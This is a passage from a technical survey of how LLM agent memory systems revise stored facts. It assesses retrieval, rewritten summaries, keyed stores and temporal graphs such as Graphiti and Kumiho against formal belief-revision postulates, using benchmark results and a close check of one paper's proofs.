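A system that has keys can also go wrong by relying on order of arrival. Yadav added a verbatim copy of each old statement after the new one, as if the agent had reopened an old file. MemStrata's accuracy on the 130 changes fell from 98.5% to 10.8%, because its rule treated the copy as another change. A guard that never reactivates a retired value restored accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also reject a genuine return to port 8000, and so violate Success. Yadav proves that no deterministic rule can handle both cases if its only inputs are keys, values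 and their order. The sequence "8000, 8080, 8000" could arise because the agent reread an old file, in which case the correct port is 8080, or because an engineer reversed the move, in which case it is 8000. The store needs separate evidence that something changed, such as an entry in the deployment log. The 130 changes are also a favourable sample, since Yadav's extractor accepted only those, out of 707 software fixes, as clean changes of a single value.

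### Whether the failure is unavoidable

The June paper describes stale answers as "a failure class RAG cannot avoid by construction", using RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) to mean plain retrieval. This is true almost by definition in that paper's tests. The two versions of a fact differed only in the value and carried no dates, so only their order of arrival showed which was current. Plain retrieval discards that order, so the model receives the same two sentences whichever came first and can only guess.

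The argument no longer applies if the program prints a date beside each record. When Murshed did this with plain similarity retrieval, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.9%, and GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 95.7%. Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of outdated and correct documents, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points, which confirmed that models rely on dates.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, built a memory that never edits what it stores. It splits dated conversations into short overlapping pieces, finds the 128 most similar to the question, and passes the 15 that a reranker scores highest to the model that answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as that model, it answered 91.0% of the questions about changed facts in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations. Two systems with more elaborate memories did better, at 95.4% and 97.4%, but most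 did worse. It scored only 46% and 54% with two different models on the conflict questions of MemoryAgentBench, the benchmark from which Poikarayil and colleagues took their invented updates. The seven other memories in that comparison all scored 40% or less.

Yadav's own later results also count against the claim. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model dated excerpts from the original conversations, without using the supersession rule, and the model correctly answered 74 of LongMemEval's 78 questions about changed facts. The score may be somewhat inflated because Yadav had used the benchmark during development. Still, stale answers are unavoidable only when the text has no dates or other signs of order. When the text has dates, how often stale answers occur depends heavily on the model reading it and the kind of question.

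### Verdict on the postulates

The percentages in this table are Murshed's, for plain similarity search with *k* = 5.

| Postulate | Whole store | Retrieved context |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Guaranteed | Met at a rate: 98.5% with full names, 89.1% with short ones |
| Inclusion | Guaranteed | Guaranteed for a fixed question and an exact search |
| Vacuity | Guaranteed | Fails when a compatible record pushes another out |
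| Consistency | Fails when a stated rule makes two records clash | Usually fails for changed facts: 97.4% of contexts held both an old and the current value |
| Extensionality | Holds for what follows from the store, once somebody has translated the records into logic | Fails, because wording affects the ranking |
| Relevance | Holds trivially, because the program deletes nothing | Fails, because the cut-off at *k* ignores whether a record contributed to a conflict |

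Dates improve the answers, but the Consistency row stays the same because both values are still in the context. Dates also preserve the order that a better program would need for lexicographic revision.

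## Memory that is summarised and rewritten

A store that keeps every message grows without limit. A summary-based memory stays small because the model rewrites its one note after each session:

*N*′ = rewrite(*N*, *H*), with |*N*′| ≤ *b*

Here *N* is the old note, *H* the new material and *b* the size limit. The new note replaces the old one, and the program puts all of it into the context window at the start of the next session. The whole store, the current view and the retrieved context are therefore the same text, and no search can miss a record. The model can also read the old belief while it writes the new note. On 10 June it could correct the port and the health check together, although the message mentions only the port. An append-only memory has no step at which this could happen.

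### From MemGPT to memory files

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gives the model two notes of this kind, a fixed-size block of text that the model edits by calling functions and a running summary of the conversation. When the context window fills up, the program removes some of the messages, and the model writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. A detail from the first week therefore stays in the summary only if the model keeps it in every later rewrite. The original messages stay in a searchable database.

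MemGPT is now called Letta. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes blocks with a label, a description and a character limit, usually 5,000 in its examples. Setting a new value replaces the entire block, and if two agents write to the same block at the same time, the last write replaces the other. One agent's correction can therefore be lost when another agent saves an unrelated one. The newer design, which Letta's *MemFS* explains, stores memory as text files in a repository managed by git, a version-control system that saves every committed edit. Background processes review recent conversations and reorganise the files, merging duplicates after making a backup.

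Claude Code also uses text files. At the start of a session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and Claude opens more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic says the program reminds Claude to "merge or drop stale entries" when the index nears the limit. If the index exceeds the limit, the program still saves it and tells Claude to rewrite it, but the next session starts without the excess. Until Claude rewrites the index, an entry's position can determine whether the entry reaches the model.

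ChatGPT's memory changes even when the user says nothing. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should be over. This helps with facts that go out of date without the user mentioning it. But the new sentence is a guess, since the user may have cancelled the trip.

### How a rewrite breaks the postulates

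Suppose the note reads "billing on 8000, health check likewise", and the agent learns that the payroll service runs on port 7000. The note and the new fact don't conflict, so under Inclusion the new note may contain only what follows from the two together. If the model writes "payroll on 7000, health check likewise", it has added a health check for payroll that doesn't follow from them. Inclusion is stricter for a belief base, where every sentence in the new store must come from the old store or the message. A reworded summary almost always fails that test, so comparing meanings is fairer.

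Relevance fails if the model corrects the port but drops the rule that the company keeps its logs for 30 days. Consistency fails if the model mixes the old and new ports, as in "billing on 8080, health check calls billing on 8000". This can be harder to detect than two conflicting records because the program has no separate values to compare.

Extensionality fails partly because models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs on the same message can produce different notes. Always picking the most likely word removes most of the variation for identical text. But messages with the same meaning, such as "moved billing-svc to 8080" and "billing now listens on 8080", may still lead to different notes.

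### Why a note of fixed size must lose facts

A better model could avoid many of these errors, but every model is subject to the size limit. Suppose an agent learns *m* independent yes-or-no facts, one at a time, and its note can hold *b* bits.

1. The facts are independent, so they can combine in 2ᵐ ways.
2. No fact contradicts an earlier one. Success requires the agent to believe each new fact, and Vacuity requires it to keep all the old ones, so after *m* messages its beliefs must include all *m* answers.
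3. Different combinations require different beliefs and therefore different notes, because the same text, read in the same way, can't express two sets of beliefs.
4. There are only 2ᵇ possible notes of *b* bits, so 2ᵐ ≤ 2ᵇ, which means *m* ≤ *b*.

Once *m* exceeds *b*, at least two combinations must be stored as the same note. For at least one of them, the agent has rejected a compatible new fact or lost an old one, so it can't satisfy both Success and Vacuity indefinitely.

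A 300-character note written in an alphabet of 100 characters holds about 1,990 bits. A port number takes 16 bits, so even a perfect code can fit at most 124 unrelated port numbers in the note. The note fits 20 if they are written as ordinary text, with entries like "billing: 8080; ". Facts that follow from a pattern take up less space, because one rule can replace a hundred entries.

A store that can grow avoids this limit. The context window is still finite, but a retrieval program selects records after the question is asked, while a summariser has to choose what to keep beforehand.

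Rewriting can also lose far more than a size limit requires. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task in AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (the word pieces that models read) and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. No size limit required the cut, though this is a single case.

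Zhang and colleagues therefore keep separate numbered entries. The model generates additions, and ordinary code adds them to the collection, so one bad reply can't erase the existing entries. But the code also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which carries the same risk as merging did in MemStrata.

### Supersede: answering from 300 characters

LongMemEval has 78 questions about facts that the user states in one session and changes in a later one. According to *MoM*, the standard version supplies about 48 sessions per question, while an "oracle" version keeps only the sessions that contain the evidence, about two per question.

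*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used the oracle version to compare two ways of answering these 78 questions. In one, the model read all the sessions together with the question. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

| Model | Full sessions | 300-character note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
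| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly from the full sessions but not from the note, and only one correctly from the note but not from the full sessions. Patel concludes that the main difficulty is maintaining the memory, because the models interpreted the updates well enough when these were in the input. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, though the sessions included her move to the suburbs. In such a case the note has lost the new fact, which is a different failure from answering with the old port.

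Sessions in the standard version average about 2,500 tokens, so the model had to reduce two sessions, perhaps 5,000 tokens, to 300 characters without knowing the question. With a Letta block of 5,000 characters, the loss over two sessions would probably be smaller.

But more space did not help with long histories. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when Patel used the version with 48 sessions. When Patel raised the limit to about 7,150 characters, accuracy stayed at 28%, because the model got four more questions right and four others wrong. A sample of 25 could easily miss a gain of 10 or 15 points, but the larger note clearly did not restore the lost accuracy. The capacity argument can't explain this, because 7,150 characters is plenty for the one fact each question needs. A more likely cause is that the model can drop that fact each time it rewrites the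 note.

Patel also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 artificial conversations, rewarding it when its final answer gave the current value. Its average reward on these conversations rose from 0.66 to 0.97 out of 1. On the 78 LongMemEval questions, its correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). Patel describes this as closing the gap, but the trained model still failed 65 questions. The model wrote both the notes and the answers, so the scores don't show whether the notes improved. Patel ran the training only once.

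For comparison, Patel cites OpenAI's own test of how well ChatGPT updates outdated context. ChatGPT's success rate on this test rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026.

### What agents lose over fifty sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) followed several kinds of memory through 50 generated sessions. The user stated some facts in the first eight sessions and never changed them, while other details changed about every two sessions.

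The "Summarize" memory rewrote everything after each session. The "Consolidating" memory kept the latest session word for word and folded older ones into a summary. Both summaries could be up to 2% of the word count of the history they covered, with a minimum of 50 words and a maximum of 4,000. In the "Self-managed" memory, the model added, edited and deleted numbered notes, and its instructions set no size limit.

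In each cell below, the first figure is the share of unchanged facts missing from memory after session 50. The second is the share of changing details for which the agent gave an outdated value.

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 88% / 56% | 56% / 13% | 22% / 36% | 60% / 35% |
| Consolidating | 88% / 19% | 97% / 4% | 30% / 25% | 88% / 13% |
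| Self-managed | 76% / 50% | 9% / 6% | 17% / 8% | 1% / 4% |
| Similarity search | 0% / 57% | 0% / 54% | 0% / 69% | 0% / 56% |

Every missing fact counts against Relevance, because the user never said anything that conflicted with it. Similarity search, by contrast, kept all the facts but produced a superseded value more than half the time. Consolidating scores well on changing details partly because of how the test is designed. When a detail changes every two sessions, its current value is often in the session that this memory keeps word for word. When a detail is missing from memory, the agent usually doesn't answer with a superseded value.

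Self-managed memory did well on both measures with every model except GPT-4o-mini. It keeps separate entries and has no size limit, and the study doesn't show which of these advantages matters more.

Zhu and colleagues traced one fact. In session 4, a user planning a skincare order mentioned being loyal to a brand called VelvetEssence. As GPT-6-luna's summary grew, the line about the brand moved towards the end. From session 31 to session 35, each rewrite exceeded the limit, so the program cut off the end, and the mention of the brand was lost.

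GPT-4o-mini's numbered notes listed VelvetEssence as the user's "preferred store", although the user had not said this. By session 12, the agent was naming a neighbour's favourite brand instead, even though the note was still there. Later, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

At session 30, the researchers also replaced the model that rewrote the memory. When another model took over a Consolidating memory built by Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts left at the end was 64 percentage points lower than in a run without the switch. A routine model upgrade can therefore replace an agent's revision operator partway through its sessions, and the new operator may be worse.

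### When forgetting is reasonable

A defender of summaries can reply that the postulates demand too much. Forgetting an old hotel room number isn't irrational, and an agent with limited space should keep what it is likely to need. This is a good objection to Vacuity as an absolute rule, since no note of limited length can satisfy it indefinitely. Belief revision theory also allows forgetting, through contraction.

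But the reply justifies dropping only the least useful facts, and most of the losses above had little to do with usefulness. The program cut the skincare brand because of its position in the text, and the update that left five notes doesn't look like a careful choice. Even a careful model has to predict which questions it will be asked, a difficulty that Zhu and colleagues call the "write-before-query barrier".

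What the agent does after forgetting also matters. An agent that detects that its memory has no port recorded can read the configuration file. GPT-6-luna mostly answered that it had no information about the brand, which is fairly harmless, while GPT-4o-mini ended up naming the favourite of the user's college roommate. A reasonable standard for a bounded note is to drop whole facts, starting with the least useful, and leave the rest unchanged.

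### What overwriting destroys

C2 requires the agent to return to 8000 if the message proves mistaken, but it cannot do so once the June note reads "billing on 8080". It also can no longer explain why it called port 8000 on 5 June or identify the source of the claim.

Saved versions make the first two possible again. In Letta's repository, a user can open the note as it stood on 5 June, so the repository in effect records transaction time for whole files. It doesn't record valid time, so a move and a corrected typo look alike unless the text explains the difference. Claude Code saves the time of the last write to a memory file, but if a file contains several claims, editing one makes them all look recent.

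A program can recover more with links to the original text, because it can use them to check a claim or rebuild a bad summary. Packer and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions about details from five earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% correctly from a summary and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the conversations themselves. In the ageing study, GPT-6-luna made errors on only 3% of questions when the researchers gave it the relevant original statements instead of its summary. These links work only while the source exists. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the transcript that supports it is gone.

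The note can also include the history, as in "port 8080 since 1 June, previously 8000". *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports 79 correct answers out of 81 with history written into the prose, compared with 72 with a graph that stored old values as separate dated links. However, such entries take up more of the note's limited space.

### Verdict on the postulates

The percentages are from the ageing study and cover all four models.

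| Postulate | Bounded note, rewritten whole | Separate notes without a size limit, with saved versions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Met at a rate, since the model or the cut-off may drop the new fact | Met at a rate, since the model may not record the new fact |
| Inclusion | Not guaranteed, and every sentence is at risk in each rewrite | Not guaranteed, but only for the notes that the model adds or edits |
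| Vacuity | Impossible to combine with Success for ever | Possible, but one update can delete compatible notes |
| Consistency | Met at a rate, since the model may blend old and new values | Met at a rate, since an outdated note may survive beside the new one |
| Extensionality | Not guaranteed, because wording and chance affect the result | Not guaranteed, for the same reasons |
| Relevance | Fails: 22–97% of unchanged facts lost | Met at a rate: 1–76% of unchanged facts lost, though saved versions make them recoverable |

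## Memory kept as keyed facts and graphs

Among the summary-based memories in the ageing study, the one made of separate notes lost the least, but a model still selected which note to change. In a keyed store, ordinary code uses the subject and relation of a new fact to determine which record it replaces. Such a store satisfies all the postulates under narrow conditions.

### Revision as overwriting one entry

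The current view of a keyed store works like a function *f* from keys to values. By May it includes these entries:

*f*(billing service, port) = 8000

*f*(payroll service, port) = 7000

A key without an entry has no known value. The rule of one value per key is a constraint on every possible world, not a record, so no new fact can remove it. To revise by the fact that key *k* has value *v*, written (*k*, *v*), the program overwrites one entry:

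*f* ∗ (*k*, *v*) = *f*[*k* ↦ *v*]

The right-hand side is the function that gives *v* for *k* and agrees with *f* on every other key.

Suppose every input is a single fact of this kind. Then *f* rules out (*k*, *v*) only if it gives *k* some other value *w*. If *k* has no entry, or already has the value *v*, all the facts can be true together. The postulates follow from this, with *f* read as a set of pairs:

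| Postulate | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Success | The new function gives *v* for *k*. |
| Inclusion | Every pair in the new function is an old pair or (*k*, *v*). |
| Vacuity | If *f* doesn't rule out (*k*, *v*), then *k* has no entry or already has *v*, so overwriting removes nothing. |
| Consistency | A function gives each key one value, so some possible world makes all its pairs true. |
| Extensionality | Of two different facts, one can be true while the other is false. Equivalent facts are therefore identical. |
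| Relevance | Only (*k*, *w*) can disappear. The surviving old pairs don't rule out (*k*, *v*), but they do once (*k*, *w*) is back. |

Superexpansion and Subexpansion also hold for lists of facts about different keys, since overwriting the entries together or one by one gives the same result.

The Darwiche–Pearl postulates concern two inputs, A and then B.

- C1 applies when B implies A. One single fact implies another only if they are the same, and writing a fact twice has the same effect as writing it once.
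- C2 applies when B contradicts A, so B must give the same key another value. B overwrites A, and the result is the same as if A had never arrived.
- C3 applies when the view would contain A after B alone. Then B is A itself or concerns another key, and A survives either way.
- C4 applies when B alone would not rule out A. Then B doesn't give A's key another value, so the key still has A's value at the end.

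Overwriting violated C2 earlier, when "not 8080" followed "8080". This derivation doesn't cover that input, because a denial gives the key no value. A store that marks old records as superseded can still restore 8000, provided the program can identify the denial as correcting a mistake rather than reporting another move.

The derivation works because a new fact conflicts with at most one stored fact. The only remainder is then the old view without that fact, so a selection function has only one option. The earlier example had two remainders because the one-port rule was itself a record that could be given up. Friedman and Halpern's complaint, that the old beliefs and the new sentence don't determine the result, doesn't apply here either.

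Adding dates changes little, because there is still only one value to replace at each instant. The instant becomes part of the key, as in (billing service, port, 28 May), and a fact with a valid period overwrites the value at every instant in that period, which may shorten the periods of several existing rows. The derivation gives no reason to believe the input, however. The false ticket about port 6666 overwrites the entry as easily as the engineer's message does.

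### Where the best case breaks

Some relations have many values, such as the languages Ana speaks, and overwriting one value with another violates Vacuity and Relevance. The designer can put the language into the key instead, so that (Ana, speaks, Dutch) has the value "yes". This keeps every language, but a new fact no longer replaces an old one. "Ben is on call this week" may mean that Ben joins Ana or that he takes over from her, and no choice of key determines which is meant.

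Rajah has the designer declare groups of relations that can't hold at the same time between the same two things. In a series of novels, "friend of" and "enemy of" belong to one group, so a later book that makes two characters enemies closes the record of their friendship. The pair of characters acts as the key and the relation as the value. Such a group doesn't catch a change from port 8000 to port 8080, because the relation stays the same and only the object changes. For other conflicts, the system can use a model's judgement.

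A report such as "billing is on 8080 or 8081" doesn't fit into the function. Suppose the view already has 8080 and the program replaces it with the phrase "8080 or 8081". The old view implied the report, so Vacuity required the program to keep 8080, but the program replaced a precise belief with a vague one. A report can also involve two keys. If the agent learns that the recorded port of either billing or payroll is wrong, but not which, it could give up either record. Each choice leaves a different remainder, and the program needs a reason to prefer one.

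General rules cause similar trouble. Suppose two services on one machine can't share a port, and payroll already uses 8080 when the message about billing arrives. Overwriting billing's entry leaves both services on 8080, so Consistency fails. A program could search for this clash, and the repair would still be unique, because the payroll record conflicts with the new fact by itself. A limit of two services per machine is harder to handle. When a new fact adds a third service, it conflicts with the two old records together, and either could be outdated. The link between a port and the health check advice is also a rule, and a function from keys to values doesn't contain it.

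The last assumption is that each thing has one name. Extensionality fails when "billing-svc" and "billing service" are separate keys for the same service. Matching names more loosely produces the opposite error. If the program stores the production and test copies of billing under one key, each new port for one copy overwrites the other's port.

Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested memory stores for both errors, using commands to delete or replace facts. In 38 cases, the same identifier appeared with different capitals, spaces or separators. In 39 others, two identifiers began alike, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x, and the store had to leave one of them unchanged. Yang's own store, Lethe, used fixed matching rules and passed 5% of the first group and 82% of the second. Letta, which searched by similarity, passed all of the first group and none of the second.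 Having a language model process the facts raised Mem0's passes from 18 to 38 in the first group but reduced them from 12 to none in the second.

Lethe handled altered and similar identifiers better when a model checked each deletion or replacement. On a smaller test set written by outsiders, Lethe with this check passed all eight cases with altered identifiers and all five with similar ones. Its total on that set rose only from 26 to 35 out of 77, partly because the scoring looked for exact words and marked some correct results as failures.

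### How Graphiti closes a fact

Zep is a commercial memory service for agents, built on the open-source engine Graphiti. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zep* how Graphiti turns messages into dated facts.

Graphiti first stores the unaltered message with the time it was sent. A model then lists the people and things in the message, using the four previous messages as context. Graphiti searches for existing nodes similar to each name by embedding and keyword, and the model determines whether the name belongs to one of them. The model then extracts facts, each of which is a relation between two different nodes, described in a sentence. A port therefore has to be a node, such as "port 8080". Rajah's system, by contrast, rejects bare figures as nodes because it treats a figure as the value of a relation. A port number would probably be kept there only in a relation's description.

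The model also dates each fact. Its instructions are to use the message's date for statements in the present tense, to convert phrases such as "two weeks ago" to dates, and to leave the field empty if the text gives no date. Each fact can have up to four times: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the engine created it, and when the engine retired it. A model then compares the new fact with related ones in the store. If the new fact contradicts an old one and their periods overlap, the engine sets the old fact's end time to the new fact's start time.

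After the message of 10 June, the fact about port 8000 would be valid from 3 March to 1 June, and the engine would have created it on 3 March and retired it on 10 June. The five-row table used two rows for this, one for the original open-ended claim and one for the shortened claim. Graphiti edits a single record, so its retirement date can't work quite like the end of transaction time. A query that left out every retired record would lose the only evidence of what the port was in April. A single record also holds only one end date. If the engineer's correction changes it to 25 May, the record no longer shows that the agent once believed the date was 1 June.

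When two facts conflict, Graphiti gives priority to the one it received later. An undated wiki page written in April but received on 25 June could therefore cause Graphiti to mark the correct port as outdated.

To answer a question, Zep searches by embedding, by keyword and by following links in the graph, then gives the model the best matches with their date ranges. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* explains that the engine marks retired facts as invalid instead of deleting them, so they stay in the graph. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval, which fits Murshed's finding that the default search put the current value first for only about a third of the questions. The model can still use the dates to answer correctly when an outdated value ranks first.

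On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, GPT-4o answered 83.3% correctly from Zep's facts and 78.2% from the full conversations. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with Zep, at 74.4% against 76.9%. With 78 questions, these are differences of only four and two answers, which are weak evidence of any effect on accuracy. Zep more clearly reduced the amount of text, with an average context of 1,600 tokens compared with 115,000 for the full conversations. Rajah found a far larger effect from dates on LongMemEval's questions about time, where accuracy was 88.1% with each fact's period in the prompt and 49.6% without it.

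Graphiti passes only 17 of the 242 cases in Yang's test. But the test checks for exact words, and Graphiti rewrites every fact, so the score is a poor guide to whether Graphiti retired the right facts.

### A graph with a separate index for the present

The bitemporal store of Niksarli and Baheti keeps each memory as text instead of extracting triples. Each memory has a permanent identity node and one version node for every change. The agent's model decides whether to save a new memory or update an existing one, so it has to match the June message to the March record. For an update, code then closes the old version's transaction time and moves the "current version" label to the new one.

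The store has two search indexes. Ordinary searches use the first, which contains only current versions, so they can't return a superseded version, whatever the model does. Graphiti's marks also show which versions are current, but a search needs a filter to use them. The store's second index contains all versions and is used for questions about the past. For these, the program fetches ten times as many candidates as it needs and discards those whose dates don't fit.

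The second search goes wrong because updates leave out the row that limits port 8000 to the time before the move. The agent's tool for past states filters by valid time, and the March version has no end date, so a search for the port billing used on 15 June matches both versions. Filtering by transaction time as well would leave nothing for April. *APEX-MEM* avoids half-closed periods by only adding records and working out the changes when a question arrives, according to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026).

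Niksarli and Baheti tried both searches on small samples from LongMemEval. On ten questions about changed facts, each search found the right text for eight. On eight questions about time, the ordinary search found it for five and the dated search for three. They attribute the lower score to the surplus candidates, which can push the right text out of the top ten. However, the program apparently loaded every message as a new memory. If so, the test never replaced a version and measured only the search.

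### Kumiho, a store with proofs

Graphiti's makers offer no formal guarantees. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, does so for a store named Kumiho. Each unit of memory is an item with a name, such as "billing-port". An item has a series of revisions, which are snapshots that nobody can edit. Tags such as "current" point to revisions and can move. Typed links record that one revision supersedes another or depends on it. The agent's belief base is the content of every revision that has a tag:

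B(τ) = ⋃ φ(τ(*t*)), for all tags *t* in use

Here τ(*t*) is the revision to which tag *t* points, and φ gives that revision's content.

| Operation | What Kumiho does |
|---|---|
| Revision by A | Creates a revision containing A, links it to the one it supersedes, and moves the "current" tag to it |
| Contraction by A | Removes the tags from all revisions that contain A, or marks the item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary searches |
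| Expansion by A | Creates a revision with the old content and A, and removes no tags |
| Rollback | Moves a tag back to an earlier revision |

Kumiho logs each movement of a tag, so it can report what the agent believed on an earlier date. This amounts to tracking transaction time, which is when a belief was recorded. The formal model has no valid time, which is when a fact was true in the world, and it treats someone moving house the same way as a corrected typo.

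Park claims that revision satisfies Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality (K∗2 to K∗6 in the paper), and that contraction satisfies Relevance and Core-Retainment. Contraction is designed not to satisfy Recovery. If the agent gives up a belief and adds it again, other beliefs from the same old revision are not restored until somebody moves the tag back.

### Checking the proofs

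Success holds because the new revision contains A and has a tag. Inclusion holds as long as the revision contains nothing else new, since no other belief then enters the base.

Vacuity fails in Park's worked example. A user who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones, so Kumiho moves the tag and "warm tones" leaves the belief base. But Park's logic treats every triple as an independent atom, so "the summary is 'warm tones'" and "the summary is 'cool tones'" can both be true. Because the new fact is consistent with the old base, Vacuity requires the store to keep both triples. Park's proof assumes that no tag has to move when there is no conflict, but under the definition of revision the tag moves every time.

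Consistency also guarantees almost nothing when atoms are independent, because no set of independent atoms can contain a contradiction. A base with both "port 8000" and "port 8080" for the same service would satisfy it. The proof of Extensionality is sound, since two different atoms are never equivalent.

The one-value rule would repair most of this, because "warm" and "cool" would then conflict and the derivation for keyed stores would apply. "Not both warm and cool" is an ordinary propositional sentence, and Park's language includes "not" and "and". A designer can add such sentences as background assumptions and stay within classical logic, where contractions that satisfy the AGM postulates always exist. Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things the logic can't express, and warns that a stronger logic would run into impossibility results like the one Flouris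 and colleagues proved for OWL. That worry seems misplaced, since the rule doesn't need a stronger logic.

The repair also needs a narrower definition of belief. In another of Park's examples, an agent revises a decision about a programming interface twice, and the first version keeps the tag "initial". The belief base includes every tagged revision, so by definition the agent still believes the first decision. Including only revisions tagged "current" would solve this.

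The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment fail when one revision contains several beliefs. Suppose an item named "server notes" contains both "billing runs on port 8000" and "the company keeps its logs for 30 days". To give up the port belief, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole revision, so the agent loses the log belief too. Both postulates allow that loss only if some set of old beliefs doesn't imply the port belief but does when the log belief is added. No such set exists, because the two beliefs are independent atoms. Park concedes in the proof that adding the second belief doesn't restore the first, and relies instead on the two having been in the same revision, but the postulates make no exception for that.

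Park's version of Relevance also omits the requirement that the set contain all the surviving beliefs, so it is the same condition as Core-Retainment. If each item holds one belief, even the stricter version holds, because contraction removes only the belief in question and the surviving beliefs serve as the required set. Park offers this arrangement as an option, but by default Kumiho replaces whole revisions. The agent then has to copy the unchanged beliefs into each new revision, which brings back the risks of a rewritten summary on a smaller scale.

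Contraction in Kumiho can also leave the unwanted sentence derivable, as Park acknowledges, because Kumiho looks only for revisions that contain that sentence. Suppose the store has "billing runs on port 8000" and "if billing runs on port 8000, the health check should call port 8000". If the agent gives up "the health check should call port 8000", Kumiho finds no revision with that sentence and changes nothing, so the sentence still follows from the two in the store. Park accepts this to avoid computing what the stored sentences imply. The problem can't arise while the base contains only independent atoms, but then the agent can't store a rule like the one about the health check.

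The same lookup violates the Levi identity, which Park says the store satisfies. Under that identity, revising by "cool" should give the same result as contracting by "not cool" and then adding "cool". No revision in Kumiho contains "not cool", so the contraction leaves "warm" in place, and adding "cool" leaves the agent with both. Direct revision leaves it with only "cool".

Park leaves the status of Superexpansion and Subexpansion (K∗7 and K∗8) open, because a proof would require an entrenchment ordering or something equivalent. An ordering might rank preferences by recency, facts by number of supporting sources, and inferences by confidence score, but Park has no way yet to combine these rankings into one. Inputs such as "either billing or payroll has moved" need such an ordering, though lists of single-valued facts don't, as the keyed derivation showed.

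### Before the triples and after the tags

Park states that the guarantees apply only after language has been converted into triples. The agent's model chooses the item's name and the wording of its content, so two messages with the same meaning may produce different triples. The formal operator also assumes that the right item to revise has already been picked. The proofs still hold if the model stores one service under two names.

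The guarantees also don't extend to the retrieved context. In a deployed Kumiho, an agent stored on 5 February that the user's favourite colour was blue, and on 7 February that it was now black. The tag moved correctly, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both revisions, with blue ranked first (4.70) and black second (3.27). Under Park's definition, a search should consider only revisions that have a tag and whose item isn't deprecated. The database query as described checks only whether the item is deprecated, so the search also returned the old revision. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to prefer the newer memory, so the answer again depends on the model.

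Park also tested the seven claimed postulates in 49 simple, multi-item, chained, temporal and adversarial scenarios. Each scenario began with an empty graph, changed some beliefs and checked the result. The adversarial ones included ten rapid revisions of one item, and items named "color" and "colour". All 49 passed, which is useful evidence that the code does what its designer intended. But replacing "warm" with "cool" violates Vacuity in Park's logic, and a revision with two unrelated beliefs violates Relevance, so the tests either left out such cases or counted them as passes.

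Kumiho scored 93.3% on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of remarks whose relevance becomes clear only much later. When the benchmark's developers repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s. The benchmark tests recall, and Park points out that none of the evaluations measures whether correct belief revision improves an agent's answers.

A background process in Kumiho can also deprecate memories that a model considers redundant or too obvious to keep. By default, it can deprecate up to half of the memories it assesses in one run, but it spares items tagged as published. Each deprecation is a contraction, but Park doesn't claim that a whole batch preserves the postulates.

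### Verdict on the postulates

The middle column is for a store that uses a model to turn text into keyed facts. The last column is for similarity search that returns only current records. If a program can turn the question into a key, it can look up the value directly and avoid the losses in the last column, but a model usually has to find the key.

| Postulate | Current view, single facts already in keyed form | Current view, facts extracted from text | Retrieved context |
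|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Guaranteed | Met at a rate, since the model may miss a fact or take it for a duplicate | Not guaranteed, because the new fact may rank too low |
| Inclusion | Guaranteed | Met at a rate, since the model may add something the text doesn't state | Not guaranteed, because an unrelated record may take a retired one's place |
| Vacuity | Guaranteed if every key really has one value | Met at a rate, since wrongly merged names erase compatible facts | Not guaranteed, because a new record can push out a compatible one |
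| Consistency | Guaranteed for the one-value rule, but not for other rules | Met at a rate: Graphiti marked 88% of replaced facts in Murshed's test | As good as the current view, since the search adds no conflicts |
| Extensionality | Guaranteed | Met at a rate, because names and relations vary with the wording | Not guaranteed if the search uses the original wording |
| Relevance | Guaranteed with one fact per record | Met at a rate, since the model may retire a fact that conflicts with nothing | Not guaranteed, because the cut-off ignores conflicts |

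## Who decides that two stored facts conflict

A keyed store can satisfy the postulates once something has determined that the old port and the new one can't both be right. The Levi identity presupposes this step, because an agent can't give up the beliefs that conflict with a new one until something has identified them. In logic, the old beliefs conflict with the new one if they imply "not 8080". An agent's notes are in ordinary language, so a fixed rule, a language model or a person has to judge whether they conflict. Choosing which fact to keep is a separate decision, which a different judge can make.

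### A rule, a model or a person

A rule based on keys, such as allowing only one value per key, takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. But it misses conflicts between facts stored under different keys, such as "billing-svc" and "billing service", and conflicts that can be found only by inference.

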